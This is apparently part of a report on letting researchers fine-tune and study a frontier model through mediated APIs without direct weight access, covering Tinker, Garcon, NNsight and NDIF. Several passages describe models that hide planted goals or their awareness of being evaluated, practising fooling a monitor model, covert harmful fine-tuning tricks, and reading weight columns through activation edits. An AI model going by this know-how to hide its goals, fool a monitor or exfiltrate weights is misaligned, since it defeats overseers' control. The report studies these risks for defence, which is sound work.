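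A small model may also show the same behaviour as a large one for a different reason. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it grows steadily with model size across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports no steady growth across 11 models. In two of its three model families, the signal of evaluation awareness peaked in later layers of small models and earlier layers of large ones. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models reacted to a prompt's format while larger ones often reasoned about the situation.

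A detector developed on a small model could therefore rely on the wrong cue in the wrong layer. None of these studies included a model near the example's 1 trillion parameters, so they are better evidence against extrapolating than for any particular pattern at that size. A sensible precaution is to test several model sizes, check whether the result changes with size, and confirm it on the strongest model using the lowest level of access that can measure it.

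### A new reinforcement learning method

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the scores that a reward model or automatic grader gives its answers. A team with a new method needs to sample answers, define its own loss (the quantity that training reduces) and update the model, all of which it can do with fine-tuning access.

The team can shortlist methods on a small model, but early scores are a poor way to choose. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour each) and found that methods that look better on a small budget can be worse on a large one. They fitted each run to a curve:

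score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which a method has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose methods X and Y both start at 0.20 with B = 1. X has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Y has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 4,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, X scores 0.35 and Y scores 0.28, but after 20,000, Y is ahead with 0.53 to X's 0.49. Khatri and colleagues found that curves fitted to the early part of stable runs closely predicted the rest, so a team can compare projected ceilings before asking for time on the strongest model.

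One large improvement in their study came from a change to the underlying software. The programs that generated answers and the programs that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using 32-bit precision for the final layer in both raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A researcher with fine-tuning access could notice this mismatch if the interface returned both sets of probabilities, but probably couldn't fix it. The researchers therefore need fine-tuning access, and a few engineers who maintain the service need to run code on the machines that hold the weights.

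### A quantization study

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, as in the 0.5 TB version of the example model. An early checkpoint is a poor substitute for the final weights in this research because it would make almost any quantization method look good. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that early checkpoints lose much less quality when quantized than fully trained models do, and attributes this to the amount of training data relative to model size.

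Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured hundreds of checkpoints from open models and found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected quantization error more than the amount of training data did. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the error stayed fairly flat over trillions of tokens, then spiked as the learning rate fell near the end. Later training on longer texts reduced the error, and a stage that taught general reasoning increased it.

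A small model that has gone through every stage of training is therefore a better substitute than an early checkpoint of the large one. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced the spike in a model with only 160 million parameters. The team can develop its method on small models, then submit the finished code as a reviewed job in the enclave. The code has to read every weight of the final model, but the researchers need only the error scores, so the compressed copy stays in the enclave.

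### A search for hidden goals

Auditors investigating a suspect model need access to that model, though they can practise on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best tool. That tool uses another model to write many opening passages, which the suspect model continues as raw text, outside the chat format.

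Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. A search should therefore start with text access, including raw continuations and the ability to write the first words of the model's answer, which many public products don't allow.

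The team shouldn't study only models with planted behaviours, because those behaviours may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops during ordinary training. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its actions were transgressive while it took them. Its awareness of being evaluated also did not always appear in its text. An auditor who reads only text can miss both kinds of awareness. The team therefore needs access to the final model's activations, and should get permission to run code beside the weights if the interface's fixed operations prove too narrow.

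### A speed optimization

Much research on model speed doesn't need trained weights. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has a *dummy loader* that fills a model with random weights for performance tests. This works for many calculations because a chip takes about as long to multiply random weights as trained ones.

Random weights are less reliable for the example model because it is a mixture of experts. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few experts spread across several machines, and the machine with the most work delays the others. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*, tested five open models with their real weights and found that random text overstated the imbalance by up to 2.35 times. Spreading the experts across more machines barely changed how concentrated the work was, because the imbalance came from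 the models' learned routing, which random weights would not preserve.

Random inputs also distort tests of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. The gain in speed depends on how predictable the text is (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026, *SPEED-Bench*).

Engineers can write and time most of their code on random weights. They can then reproduce the trained model's distribution of work without the model itself by replaying a record of how many tokens each expert received from real text. If the example model has 128 experts in each of its 100 layers, that record is 12,800 numbers per batch, or about 51 kilobytes at 4 bytes each. The final timing can run as a reviewed job in the enclave. An early checkpoint would also work for the intermediate tests if its token counts resemble those of the finished model.

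## Training and fine-tuning through a mediated API

Older fine-tuning services are too limited for a team with a new reinforcement learning method. According to Redwood Research, customers of OpenAI's services upload training data, and OpenAI trains the model on it with its own algorithm. This keeps the weights away from customers but also prevents researchers from training with an algorithm they wrote themselves.

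Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, breaks training into smaller operations that a researcher calls one at a time from a Python script on an ordinary computer. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the script controls the data, the loss and the order of the steps, while the company's servers do all the calculations on the model.

### Tinker's operations

1. The script names a base model and asks for an adapter. The server attaches a new one to the model and returns an identifier for it.
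2. The script sends a batch of examples and chooses a loss. The server runs the model on the examples (the forward pass), then computes the adapter's gradients (the backward pass). It stores them and returns the loss and the log-probability of each target token.
3. The script asks for an optimizer step, and the server updates the adapter with the stored gradients. Because this is a separate call, a researcher can add up gradients from several batches before making one update.
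4. The script asks for samples. The server saves the current adapter, generates answers with it and returns them.
5. The researcher can download the adapter.

The supervised loop below trains a model to imitate example answers. The function names are simplified. Right arrows mark what the script sends over the network, and left arrows mark what it receives.

```
adapter = create_adapter("example-model", rank=32)
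    # → model name, rank        ← adapter identifier
for batch in examples:
    forward_backward(adapter, batch, "cross_entropy")
        # → tokens, weights     ← log-probabilities, loss
    optimizer_step(adapter, learning_rate)
        # → settings            ← confirmation
save(adapter)
    # → name                    ← path to a file on the server
```

Cross-entropy is the sum of −w × log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The weight w is usually 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the prompt, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

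In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself and the script grades them:

```
adapter = create_adapter("example-model", rank=32)
for problems in batches:
    sampler = save_for_sampling(adapter)
        # → request             ← sampler identifier
    answers, q = sample(sampler, problems, 16)
        # → prompts             ← answers, log-probabilities q
    rewards = grade(answers)                      # local
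    advantages = rewards - mean_per_problem       # local
    forward_backward(adapter, answers, q, advantages,
                     "importance_sampling")
        # → tokens, q, advantages   ← log-probabilities p, loss
    optimizer_step(adapter, learning_rate)
        # → settings            ← confirmation
```

If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives correct answers an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, and training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The loss multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability in the training software to its probability in the sampling software. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains that this ratio corrects for differences between the two. The researcher receives both sets of log-probabilities and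 so can notice the kind of mismatch that Khatri and colleagues found.

The script and server exchange a lot of text during training, although the weights never cross the network. Suppose each step covers 64 problems with 16 answers of 10,000 tokens each. At 4 bytes per value, the script and server exchange about 250 MB per step, which takes a fifth of a second at 10 gigabits per second. After 1,000 steps the researcher has received about a million reasoning traces, so an ordinary experiment can produce the bulk collection that a company wants to restrict. The script should run on the protected research network so that the traces can stay there.

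### Losses the researcher writes

Tinker also accepts losses that Thinking Machines didn't write. The server doesn't need the researcher's code for this, as Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* shows:

1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log-probability ℓ of each target token.
2. The script computes the loss L from those values on the researcher's machine.
3. The script also computes g = ∂L/∂ℓ for each token, meaning how much the loss would change if that log-probability changed slightly.
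4. The server receives the g values, treats them as constants, and runs a forward and backward pass on the simpler loss Σ gℓ.

By the chain rule, Σ gℓ has the same gradient as L with respect to the adapter. For example, if L = ℓ² and a token has ℓ = −2, then g = 2ℓ = −4, and the server needs only this value of g for that token.

This design helps security as well as convenience, because researchers can define their own loss functions without running arbitrary code beside the weights. A custom loss takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in one and up to three times as long. It can use only log-probabilities, so researchers can't use it to train directly against the model's activations.

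Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference describes a newer option in which the server runs the custom loss in a single pass. This should be faster, but if a company let staff supply the loss code, it would have to review and isolate that code like any other job in the enclave.

### LoRA and the size of an adapter

Tinker trains adapters by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

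W′ = W + (α/r)BA

For a matrix with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, B has 16,384 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 16,384 columns. The rank r determines how much the adapter can learn, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. At rank 32:

Original matrix: 16,384 × 16,384 = 268 million parameters
Adapter: 2 × 16,384 × 32 = 1.05 million parameters, or 0.4%

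Adapting one such matrix in each of the example model's 100 layers would take about 210 MB at 2 bytes per parameter. Adapting the whole model at rank 32 would take about 8 GB, because most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are in the experts. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes dividing the rank by the number of experts active for each token, which would shrink the adapter to about 1 GB if eight were active.

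### Does LoRA train as well as changing every weight?

LoRA seems to match full fine-tuning for much of the training that follows pre-training. Thinking Machines compared LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher, so anyone who reused the rate for full fine-tuning would underestimate LoRA's performance. On small and medium-sized supervised datasets, the two methods performed equally well.

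LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In some tests, large batches also hurt LoRA more, and raising the rank didn't help. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters on the layers that contain most of the model's parameters, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 LoRA adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to the common training method it used, which gets only about one bit of information from each graded answer. One experiment had roughly 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits, and the adapter had 3 million parameters to store them in. By the same reasoning, the company predicted, but had not tested, that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from 5.3 million answers.

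Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Its reinforcement learning tests used mathematics problems and models of about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in the example. HackerNoon's *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA's Effectiveness in Model Training*, a repost of an academic study, reports that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics, though the model also retained more of what it had learned before.

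The results are compatible if the amount of training data explains the difference, and Thinking Machines accepts that LoRA underperforms on very large datasets. But the forgetting result is a problem for some research even when LoRA reaches the same score. A team studying what the company's full training run makes a model forget could get the wrong answer from an adapter, so it would need at least one comparison with full-weight training.

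### Speed and cost

LoRA saves memory because researchers can share one copy of the base model. If ten people fully fine-tuned the example model at once, they would need ten training states of 12 TB each. With 210 MB adapters, they would share a 1 TB copy and each add about 1.3 GB, not counting gradients and activations. Each training pass also takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, because the server doesn't calculate gradients for W itself.

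Tinker trains several users' adapters on the same pool of machines. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes the pool as working in fixed cycles, each of which can include work for many adapters. One researcher's small batch or slow script therefore doesn't leave expensive chips idle, but a small batch takes as long as a large one.

Network delay can also make a researcher miss cycles. A script that waits for the gradients before requesting the optimizer step uses three cycles per update, while a script that sends both requests together uses one. In the service's first year, Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures* listed a cycle as taking about 10 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 updates take 8.3 hours with the first script and 2.8 hours with the second. The fix is easy once someone knows about it, but a company that moved its staff to such an API would have to teach them to write scripts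 this way.

Redwood's author did not know whether such an API is less efficient overall than direct training. Round trips and reduced flexibility lower its efficiency, but shared batches raise it. The answer probably depends on the work. Many small experiments on one model can share machines well, while a single run that fills a cluster gains nothing from sharing.

### Work the API doesn't cover

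The interface does not require LoRA. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a similar server that accepts either an adapter or full-weight training. Tinker still offers only LoRA, although at launch Thinking Machines listed full fine-tuning among its expected features. With full-weight training, each project needs its own copy of the model, and most of the savings disappear. Every saved checkpoint is also a new copy of the model, so the download function that is tolerable for adapters would give researchers the model's weights.

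Engineers can't use Tinker's operations to test custom kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. All users benefit from the kernels that Thinking Machines' own engineers optimize, but they can't substitute others. Researchers also can't replace the attention mechanism or try a new routing scheme for the experts, and they can use only the two optimizers that the service supports. A company could add operations for common requests, but a new architecture is by definition one that the server can't yet run. That work still needs code access, preferably on small or untrained models.

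### Tinker in 2026, and the evidence of internal use

*One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the service had added over 20 models to its original 14, with sizes from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One of them is the company's own *Inkling* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, so the interface works for a model about as large as the example. The company had also added detailed access roles, an audit log and private network connections.

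Other companies offer the same design. Fireworks AI uses Tinker's software kit for custom losses on its own servers, and Baseten supports nearly identical operations. AgentScope shows how to connect the Tinker client to a server on the user's own machine. A frontier developer that wanted such an interface wouldn't have to design it from scratch or send its weights to a vendor.

There is little evidence that any frontier developer already uses a mediated training API. Thinking Machines says it launched Tinker to offer "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally", but names no lab. Redwood's author guessed that most fine-tuning researchers at these companies still run scripts with access to the weights, but also wrote that many company staff had known about designs this good before he did. Staff may know of such a design, or have it available, without being required to use it.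 The API improves security only if everyone must use it, because an optional one leaves the old route to the weights open.

Tinker's record is also weak evidence of how well the design resists theft. All of Tinker's base models have open weights, so an attacker can download them legally and has no reason to break into the server for them.

### Checks on the server

A researcher with direct access to the weights can train and run a model without leaving any record of its answers. Redwood warns that the researcher could misuse the model, or privately practise fooling a model that the company uses as a monitor. With an API, the company can log every prompt, training example and answer. It should also log the loss values and optimizer settings, so that an investigator can use them with the data to retrain a suspicious adapter and see what it does. When an AI agent uses the API, the log should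 identify both the agent and the person it works for.

Harmful fine-tuning is harder to deal with. A filter that checks only the training text will miss some simple attacks. For example, a researcher could submit thousands of polite refusals with negative advantages. The text looks safe, but training on it this way teaches the model to stop refusing. The filter has to check the advantages along with the text, and with a custom loss it has to interpret the g values instead. Someone could also teach the model a private code through examples that look harmless, then use the code to make harmful requests. Redwood considers it unclear whether a company can prevent or detect covert malicious fine-tuning at all.

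Safety researchers need some harmful examples to build test models like those of Sheshadri and colleagues, so a company should not ban them all. It can require specific permission for such work, keep the resulting adapters available only to the project, test them before anyone else uses them, and delete them on a set date. These measures limit what a harmful adapter can do even if the filter misses it. The researcher with permission could still ask the adapted model for dangerous information, so its answers need closer monitoring than most.

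Adapter downloads should be off by default. Tinker lets users export adapters because its customers want to run them elsewhere, but a company's own researchers can usually sample from an adapter on the server where it was trained. A downloaded adapter reveals the widths of the layers it modifies, and it also helps a thief who already has the base model's weights.

Some projects need the adapter file itself, for instance to study how training changed the adapter's matrices. The researcher can work on it within the research network, and a reviewer can check any request to move it outside. Thinking Machines' export function can encrypt an adapter for up to ten named recipients, and it would be sensible to require this encryption for approved exports. The server should refuse to merge any adapter, however small, into the base weights for download.

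The server still has to withstand attack, since a researcher who breaks into it gets everything the API was meant to withhold. Redwood thinks defending the server is far easier than stopping misuse by people who already have the weights. That seems right, because a server that runs only a handful of fixed operations exposes much less to attack than a machine on which hundreds of people run their own programs. The API also needs to limit the log-probabilities it returns, because an interface that gives exact values for any token a researcher names reveals at least as much as the ones Carlini and colleagues exploited.

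## Doing interpretability without the weight files

A training API such as Tinker returns answers and log-probabilities, which isn't enough for a researcher who wants to know how the model arrived at an answer. Interpretability researchers read and change values inside the network, which is why Redwood Research made them its main exception. But most interpretability methods use the weights only to run the model, so researchers need a server that can run it and seldom need to see the weights themselves.

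### What each method needs from the model

Much of this work takes place on the residual stream, a running record that the model keeps for each token. In the example model, the record is a list of 16,384 numbers. Each layer reads it, computes something from this token and earlier ones, and adds the result:

h₄₁ = h₄₀ + (output of layer 41)

Here h₄₀ is the record after layer 40. Reading activations usually means copying the record at one or more layers while the model processes a text.

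A probe turns those numbers into a score for one property, such as whether a statement is a lie:

score = w · h + b

The simplest way to find w is to average the activations over many true statements and over many lies, then subtract one average from the other. The researcher has to supply the labelled examples.

Patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. Suppose the prompt is "Anna lives in Rome, so her country is" and the model scores "Italy" 4 points above "Japan". With "Tokyo" in place of "Rome", it scores "Japan" 4 points above "Italy". The researcher copies the layer 40 activation at "Rome" into the same position in the Tokyo run. If the model now scores "Italy" 2 points above "Japan", the patch has moved the result 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 75%. The activation therefore carries much of the information the model uses to name the country.

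Steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream activation h while the model generates text, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If v came from a probe for lying, the researcher can see whether adding it makes the model less honest.

Attribution by gradients is a faster, rougher alternative to patching. Testing 10 words at 100 layers takes 1,000 patched runs. A gradient shows how much the preference for "Italy" would change if each activation changed slightly, so one backward pass yields an estimate for all 1,000 patches:

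estimated effect = (Rome activation − Tokyo activation) · gradient

The estimate can be inaccurate when the model responds unevenly to large changes, so researchers confirm the important cases by patching. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* presents a more elaborate form of attribution for open models, which produces graphs that partially reveal the steps behind a particular output.

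A sparse autoencoder needs far more data. Training adjusts it to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features, usually by reducing a loss such as:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of many features. The autoencoder never touches the model's weights, but someone has to run the model over an enormous amount of text to produce the activations.

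Only direct analysis of weight matrices requires the weights as data. For example, a researcher might compare a matrix before and after fine-tuning, or calculate its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Even for this work, the server could do the calculation and return only the result, if the researcher knows in advance what to request.

| Method | What the server has to do | Smallest useful result for the example model |
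|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Run the model and copy values at named points | 33 KB per token and layer |
| Training a probe | Read activations for labelled examples and fit the probe | 33 KB |
| Patching | Run the model twice and replace values in one run | One score per patch |
| Steering | Add a vector while the model writes | The answer's text |
| Attribution by gradients | Run forward and backward passes | 200 KB for 1,000 tokens at every layer |
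| Training a sparse autoencoder | Collect activations in bulk and train a second network | A list of active features, if the autoencoder stays on the server |
| Analysing a weight matrix | Read the weights and run the requested calculation | 33 KB of singular values |

### Why the analysis has to run beside the model

The smallest useful results are tiny, but the activations behind them are not. One million tokens is a modest sample for training a probe. At 2 bytes per value:

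16,384 values × 2 bytes × 1 million tokens = 33 GB per layer
33 GB × 100 layers = 3.3 TB

The full set of activations is 3.3 TB, more than three times the size of the 1 TB of weights. At 10 gigabits per second, one layer's activations take 26 seconds to download and all 100 layers take 44 minutes. That delay is tolerable, and security is a stronger objection. A connection that lets a researcher take out all the activations also lets them take out the weights. Both are large arrays of numbers, and someone could label a piece of the weights as activations.

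Even if researchers download activations from only one layer at a time, a cap on outbound data that allows their work would also be high enough to let the weights out. Thirty researchers who each export 33 GB a day together move about as much data as a full copy of the model. Sparse autoencoders require even more. If training one takes 500 million activations, those from a single layer come to 16 TB.

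If the analysis runs beside the model, the server can average the 33 GB of raw activations into a 33 KB probe and then delete them. The probe is a millionth of the size, so a tight limit on exports barely hinders the researcher. But once the activations are deleted, the researcher can't return to them with a new question. The server should therefore keep recent activations inside the enclave for a few days, so that another approved calculation can use them without running the model again.

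### Garcon, Anthropic's tool from 2021

Anthropic had a remote interpretability tool years before the current concern with secure research environments. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a server that loads a model across as many chips as it needs and lets researchers work on it from a notebook. Anthropic built it because ordinary notebook methods stopped working once a model no longer fitted on one machine.

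Garcon gives names to points inside the model where researchers can attach their own Python functions. When a text runs through the model, the function receives the activations at that point and can save them, summarise them or return changed values for the model to continue with. It can also keep a running result between texts, such as the ten tokens that most strongly activate each neuron, while the server works through millions of passages. Elhage and colleagues estimated that sending all the activations back to the researcher would make this kind of search orders of magnitude slower.

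The tool took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied on Anthropic's existing infrastructure. By the end of 2021 the interpretability team used it for essentially all its work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook, because using a server with the model already loaded saved time. This suggests that researchers will accept a remote interface when it is faster than loading the model themselves.

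However, Garcon does not prevent researchers from accessing the weights. It accepts arbitrary Python, which can read anything on the server, and it has a function that returns any weight matrix. Researchers could also download the weights from storage. A company could reuse Garcon's method of running calculations on the server that holds the data, but it would have to replace the part that accepts code.

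### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Universities have made the best-documented attempt at doing interpretability without the weight files. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a connected service that runs those experiments on shared copies of large open models. Northeastern University built NDIF with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

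NDIF was created because of the cost of running large models, rather than to keep weights secret. In a sample of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Better open models existed, but many laboratories couldn't run them. NDIF's models include Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and users can request others, including training checkpoints (NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*).

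In NNsight's notation, slightly simplified, a researcher could score a 1,000-token document with a probe at layer 40, then steer the model and see how its next word changes:

```
with model.trace(document, remote=True):
    h = model.layers[40].output
        # stays on the server: 33 MB
    scores = (h @ probe).save()
        # returns: 1,000 numbers, 2 KB
    model.layers[40].output[:] = h + 4 * direction
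        # changes what layer 41 receives
    word = model.output.logits[:, -1].argmax(-1).save()
        # returns: one token
```

In the 2024 design, the request travels as follows:

1. The researcher's computer loads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights.
2. NNsight records the operations inside the block instead of carrying them out. It arranges them in an "intervention graph", which links each operation to the values it uses and produces.
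3. Some links carry values out of the model into the experiment, as when the probe reads layer 40. Others carry values back, as when the steered activation replaces the original. The graph may not contain a loop, so a researcher can't use layer 60's output to change layer 40 in the same pass.
4. The library can check the shapes of the arrays locally, which catches many mistakes before they use any time on the server.
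5. NNsight writes the graph as JSON, a text format for structured data, and sends it to NDIF.
6. NDIF passes the graph to every machine that holds part of the model. The machines run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the marked points.
7. One machine gathers the results, and the researcher's computer downloads the values marked with `.save()`. The server discards the others.

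Researchers can use the method to run quite intrusive experiments. In one of the paper's examples, setting three neurons in layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10 changed its completion of "The truth is the" from a sentence about truth to one about a lie. NNsight supports all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, as well as gradients and training loops.

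Because a graph doesn't permanently alter the model, several researchers can use the same copy. With Garcon, one person's arbitrary code could interfere with another's, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider sharing a Garcon server unsafe. Without sharing, each researcher would need a private copy of the example model, which would occupy at least six chips.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 short texts, using models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The network added a roughly constant delay, but running the experiments remotely on NDIF was faster than running them locally for models with at least 3 billion parameters. NDIF's clearest advantage was that it kept models loaded, while researchers using their own machines had to load the model first, which took longer for larger models. A company that already keeps models running for its staff would gain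 less from remote execution.

The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a service that sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then takes them back. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching because the activations stayed on the server. This is a reason to run analysis on the server even when security doesn't require it.

NDIF has not had to guard secret weights. Its users work with a copy of the model's parameters, which prevents them from damaging the original, but the copy would be just as useful to a thief. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could feasibly adopt the system for proprietary models. A company that did so would have to block operations that return weights and limit what `.save()` can send out.

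### The European pilot

A small European trial gives some idea of what researchers find difficult about studying models remotely. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes setting up an NDIF-compatible service at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers in seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants, used it between 12 May and 25 June 2025. The server had eight 48 GB graphics cards. Most users worked on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) or a DeepSeek model (8 billion), and some used a 70-billion-parameter model that filled five of the cards.

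Use rose to more than 700 requests on one day near the end. Patching and the "logit lens" were among the most popular methods. The logit lens applies the model's final layer to a middle layer's activations to show which word the model would predict at that point.

Users' most telling complaint was that downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. Models also froze, jobs stopped partway through, and some models crashed when split across several GPUs. The service had no built-in way to train sparse autoencoders remotely. Users asked for automatic retries, compressed results and the ability to chain several steps in one request, such as picking the most active neurons and then training a probe on them. Most of these changes would have the server do more work before it returns anything.

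Users rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. About half of those who gave estimates said the service saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. This breakdown is consistent with only six people giving estimates, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback. Users also valued not needing powerful machines of their own. Staff at a frontier company already have such machines, so the pilot is not evidence that they would save time by giving up direct access.

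### A fixed menu or arbitrary code

An interpretability interface has to limit what researchers can ask the server to do. A fixed menu might allow "read layer 40" and "add this vector" and reject everything else. Engineers can then test each operation, limit its output and check how it behaves in combination with the others. Running arbitrary code lets researchers try ideas that nobody foresaw, but it amounts to raw weight access. NNsight's graph is a middle option, because the server can inspect a list of known operations more easily than a program.

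Later versions of NNsight send functions as source code, with a list of Python modules that the code may import. *nnsight*, the library's page, tells users to write ordinary Python. This is convenient, but the server now has to determine whether a program is safe, which is much harder than checking a graph against a list of operations.

*vLLM-Lens* (2026), a tool whose code is in a UK government repository, shows what researchers can do with a small set of operations. It adds two main operations to the vLLM software, one that returns the residual stream and one that adds steering vectors to it. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations on Kimi-K2.5, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on four machines with four chips each. This at least shows that such methods can run at the example model's size.

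In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the tool was about 20% slower than plain vLLM but 8 to 45 times faster than the alternatives its developers tried. However, the developers had tuned the tool for the cluster they tested on, and an unreleased version of NNsight largely closed the gap on a single chip. An interpretability tool therefore doesn't have to be limited to a few operations to be fast. The developers also planned to add a Garcon-style interface, which suggests that the tool's two operations were not enough.

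In an online discussion of Redwood's article on Tinker, one participant thought that a menu that let researchers cache residual streams and add to them, even at a single layer, would make "a significant majority" of frontier interpretability possible. Another agreed, saying that the field had largely moved from detailed patching of attention heads to work on the residual stream. The second participant added that the calculations are usually trivial and had never noticeably slowed their own use of vLLM.

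Other participants raised several objections:

- **More operations mean more ways to combine them.** A pair of operations that are harmless on their own might together give users something the company meant to withhold.
- **The server may have to wait.** If a function that changes activations runs on the researcher's machine, the model can't continue until the answer comes back. With a 20-millisecond round trip for each of 1,000 tokens, the model stands idle for 20 seconds and may hold up other people's requests.
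- **The data is large.** Researchers usually want to analyse activations in bulk, so a company needs somewhere to keep and process them without letting them out.
- **Submitted code is a larger target.** One participant reported that NNsight's engineers saw little risk in its simple operations, but even a restricted route for code gives an attacker far more to work with than Tinker does.

Running the function on the server resolves the concern about waiting but makes the concern about submitted code more serious. Offering a menu of tested functions that run on the server avoids most of both problems.

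The claim about a significant majority is informal, and nobody in the discussion counted projects, but it is fairly consistent with the methods described above. Reading, probing and steering fit directly. So does layer-level patching, since replacing one activation with another is the same as adding the difference between them. Sparse autoencoders fit if the server can also train them. Gradients need an additional operation, and analysis of weight matrices doesn't fit.

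The places where the menu lets researchers read and write activations also affect how easily they could steal weights. A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. A researcher who can set one entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0 can read one column of W from the output. In the example model, 16,384 such inputs reveal a whole matrix, and the server could process them together like the tokens of a document. An interface that gives access to the inside of every layer, as NNsight does, therefore needs strict limits even if it never returns a file of weights.

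Letting researchers read the residual stream between layers is safer because each layer performs many calculations, most of them nonlinear, between one reading and the next. A thief would have to train an imitation of the layer rather than work out its matrices directly. The exceptions are the start of the model, where a single matrix turns tokens into activations, and the end, where a single matrix turns activations into scores.

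A reasonable design would let researchers read, add to and patch the residual stream, compute gradients there, and train probes on it as standard operations, while the server computes summaries. Researchers who need access inside a layer would submit code for review. The draft SL5 standard would have interpretability run as signed code.

### What stays slow or impossible

Open-ended study of weight matrices is the hardest work to do without the weight files. A researcher can request singular values remotely, but one looking for an unexpected pattern doesn't yet know what to request. Researchers can do part of this work by submitting code for review, but this adds a delay after every new idea. For some questions, it would be enough to practise on an open model and then submit a finished analysis. Finding a pattern that exists only in the frontier model would take many rounds of submission.

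Methods that choose each step from the last result are also slow if every step is a separate request. Suppose a search for the parts of the model that produce a behaviour takes 2,000 patches, and each request spends 3 seconds in transit and in the queue. The researcher waits an hour and 40 minutes beyond the computing time. Sending the whole search to the server as one request removes nearly all of that wait, but the interface must then allow loops and conditions, which makes it more like a programming language.

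Using sparse autoencoders is possible but expensive, because the company has to provide storage, chips, and tools for browsing the resulting features inside the enclave. A team that can't browse the features there will ask to export the autoencoder, and a 17 GB file is hard to review.

Debugging is harder for everyone in an enclave. *vLLM-Lens* describes NNsight's graphs as challenging to debug, even though its developers controlled the machines they worked on. In an enclave, an error message may also contain activations or details of the architecture, so the company may shorten it until it is no longer useful.

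### How to notice a silent error

In this kind of research, silent errors are more dangerous than crashes because wrong activations look like any other list of numbers, and nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

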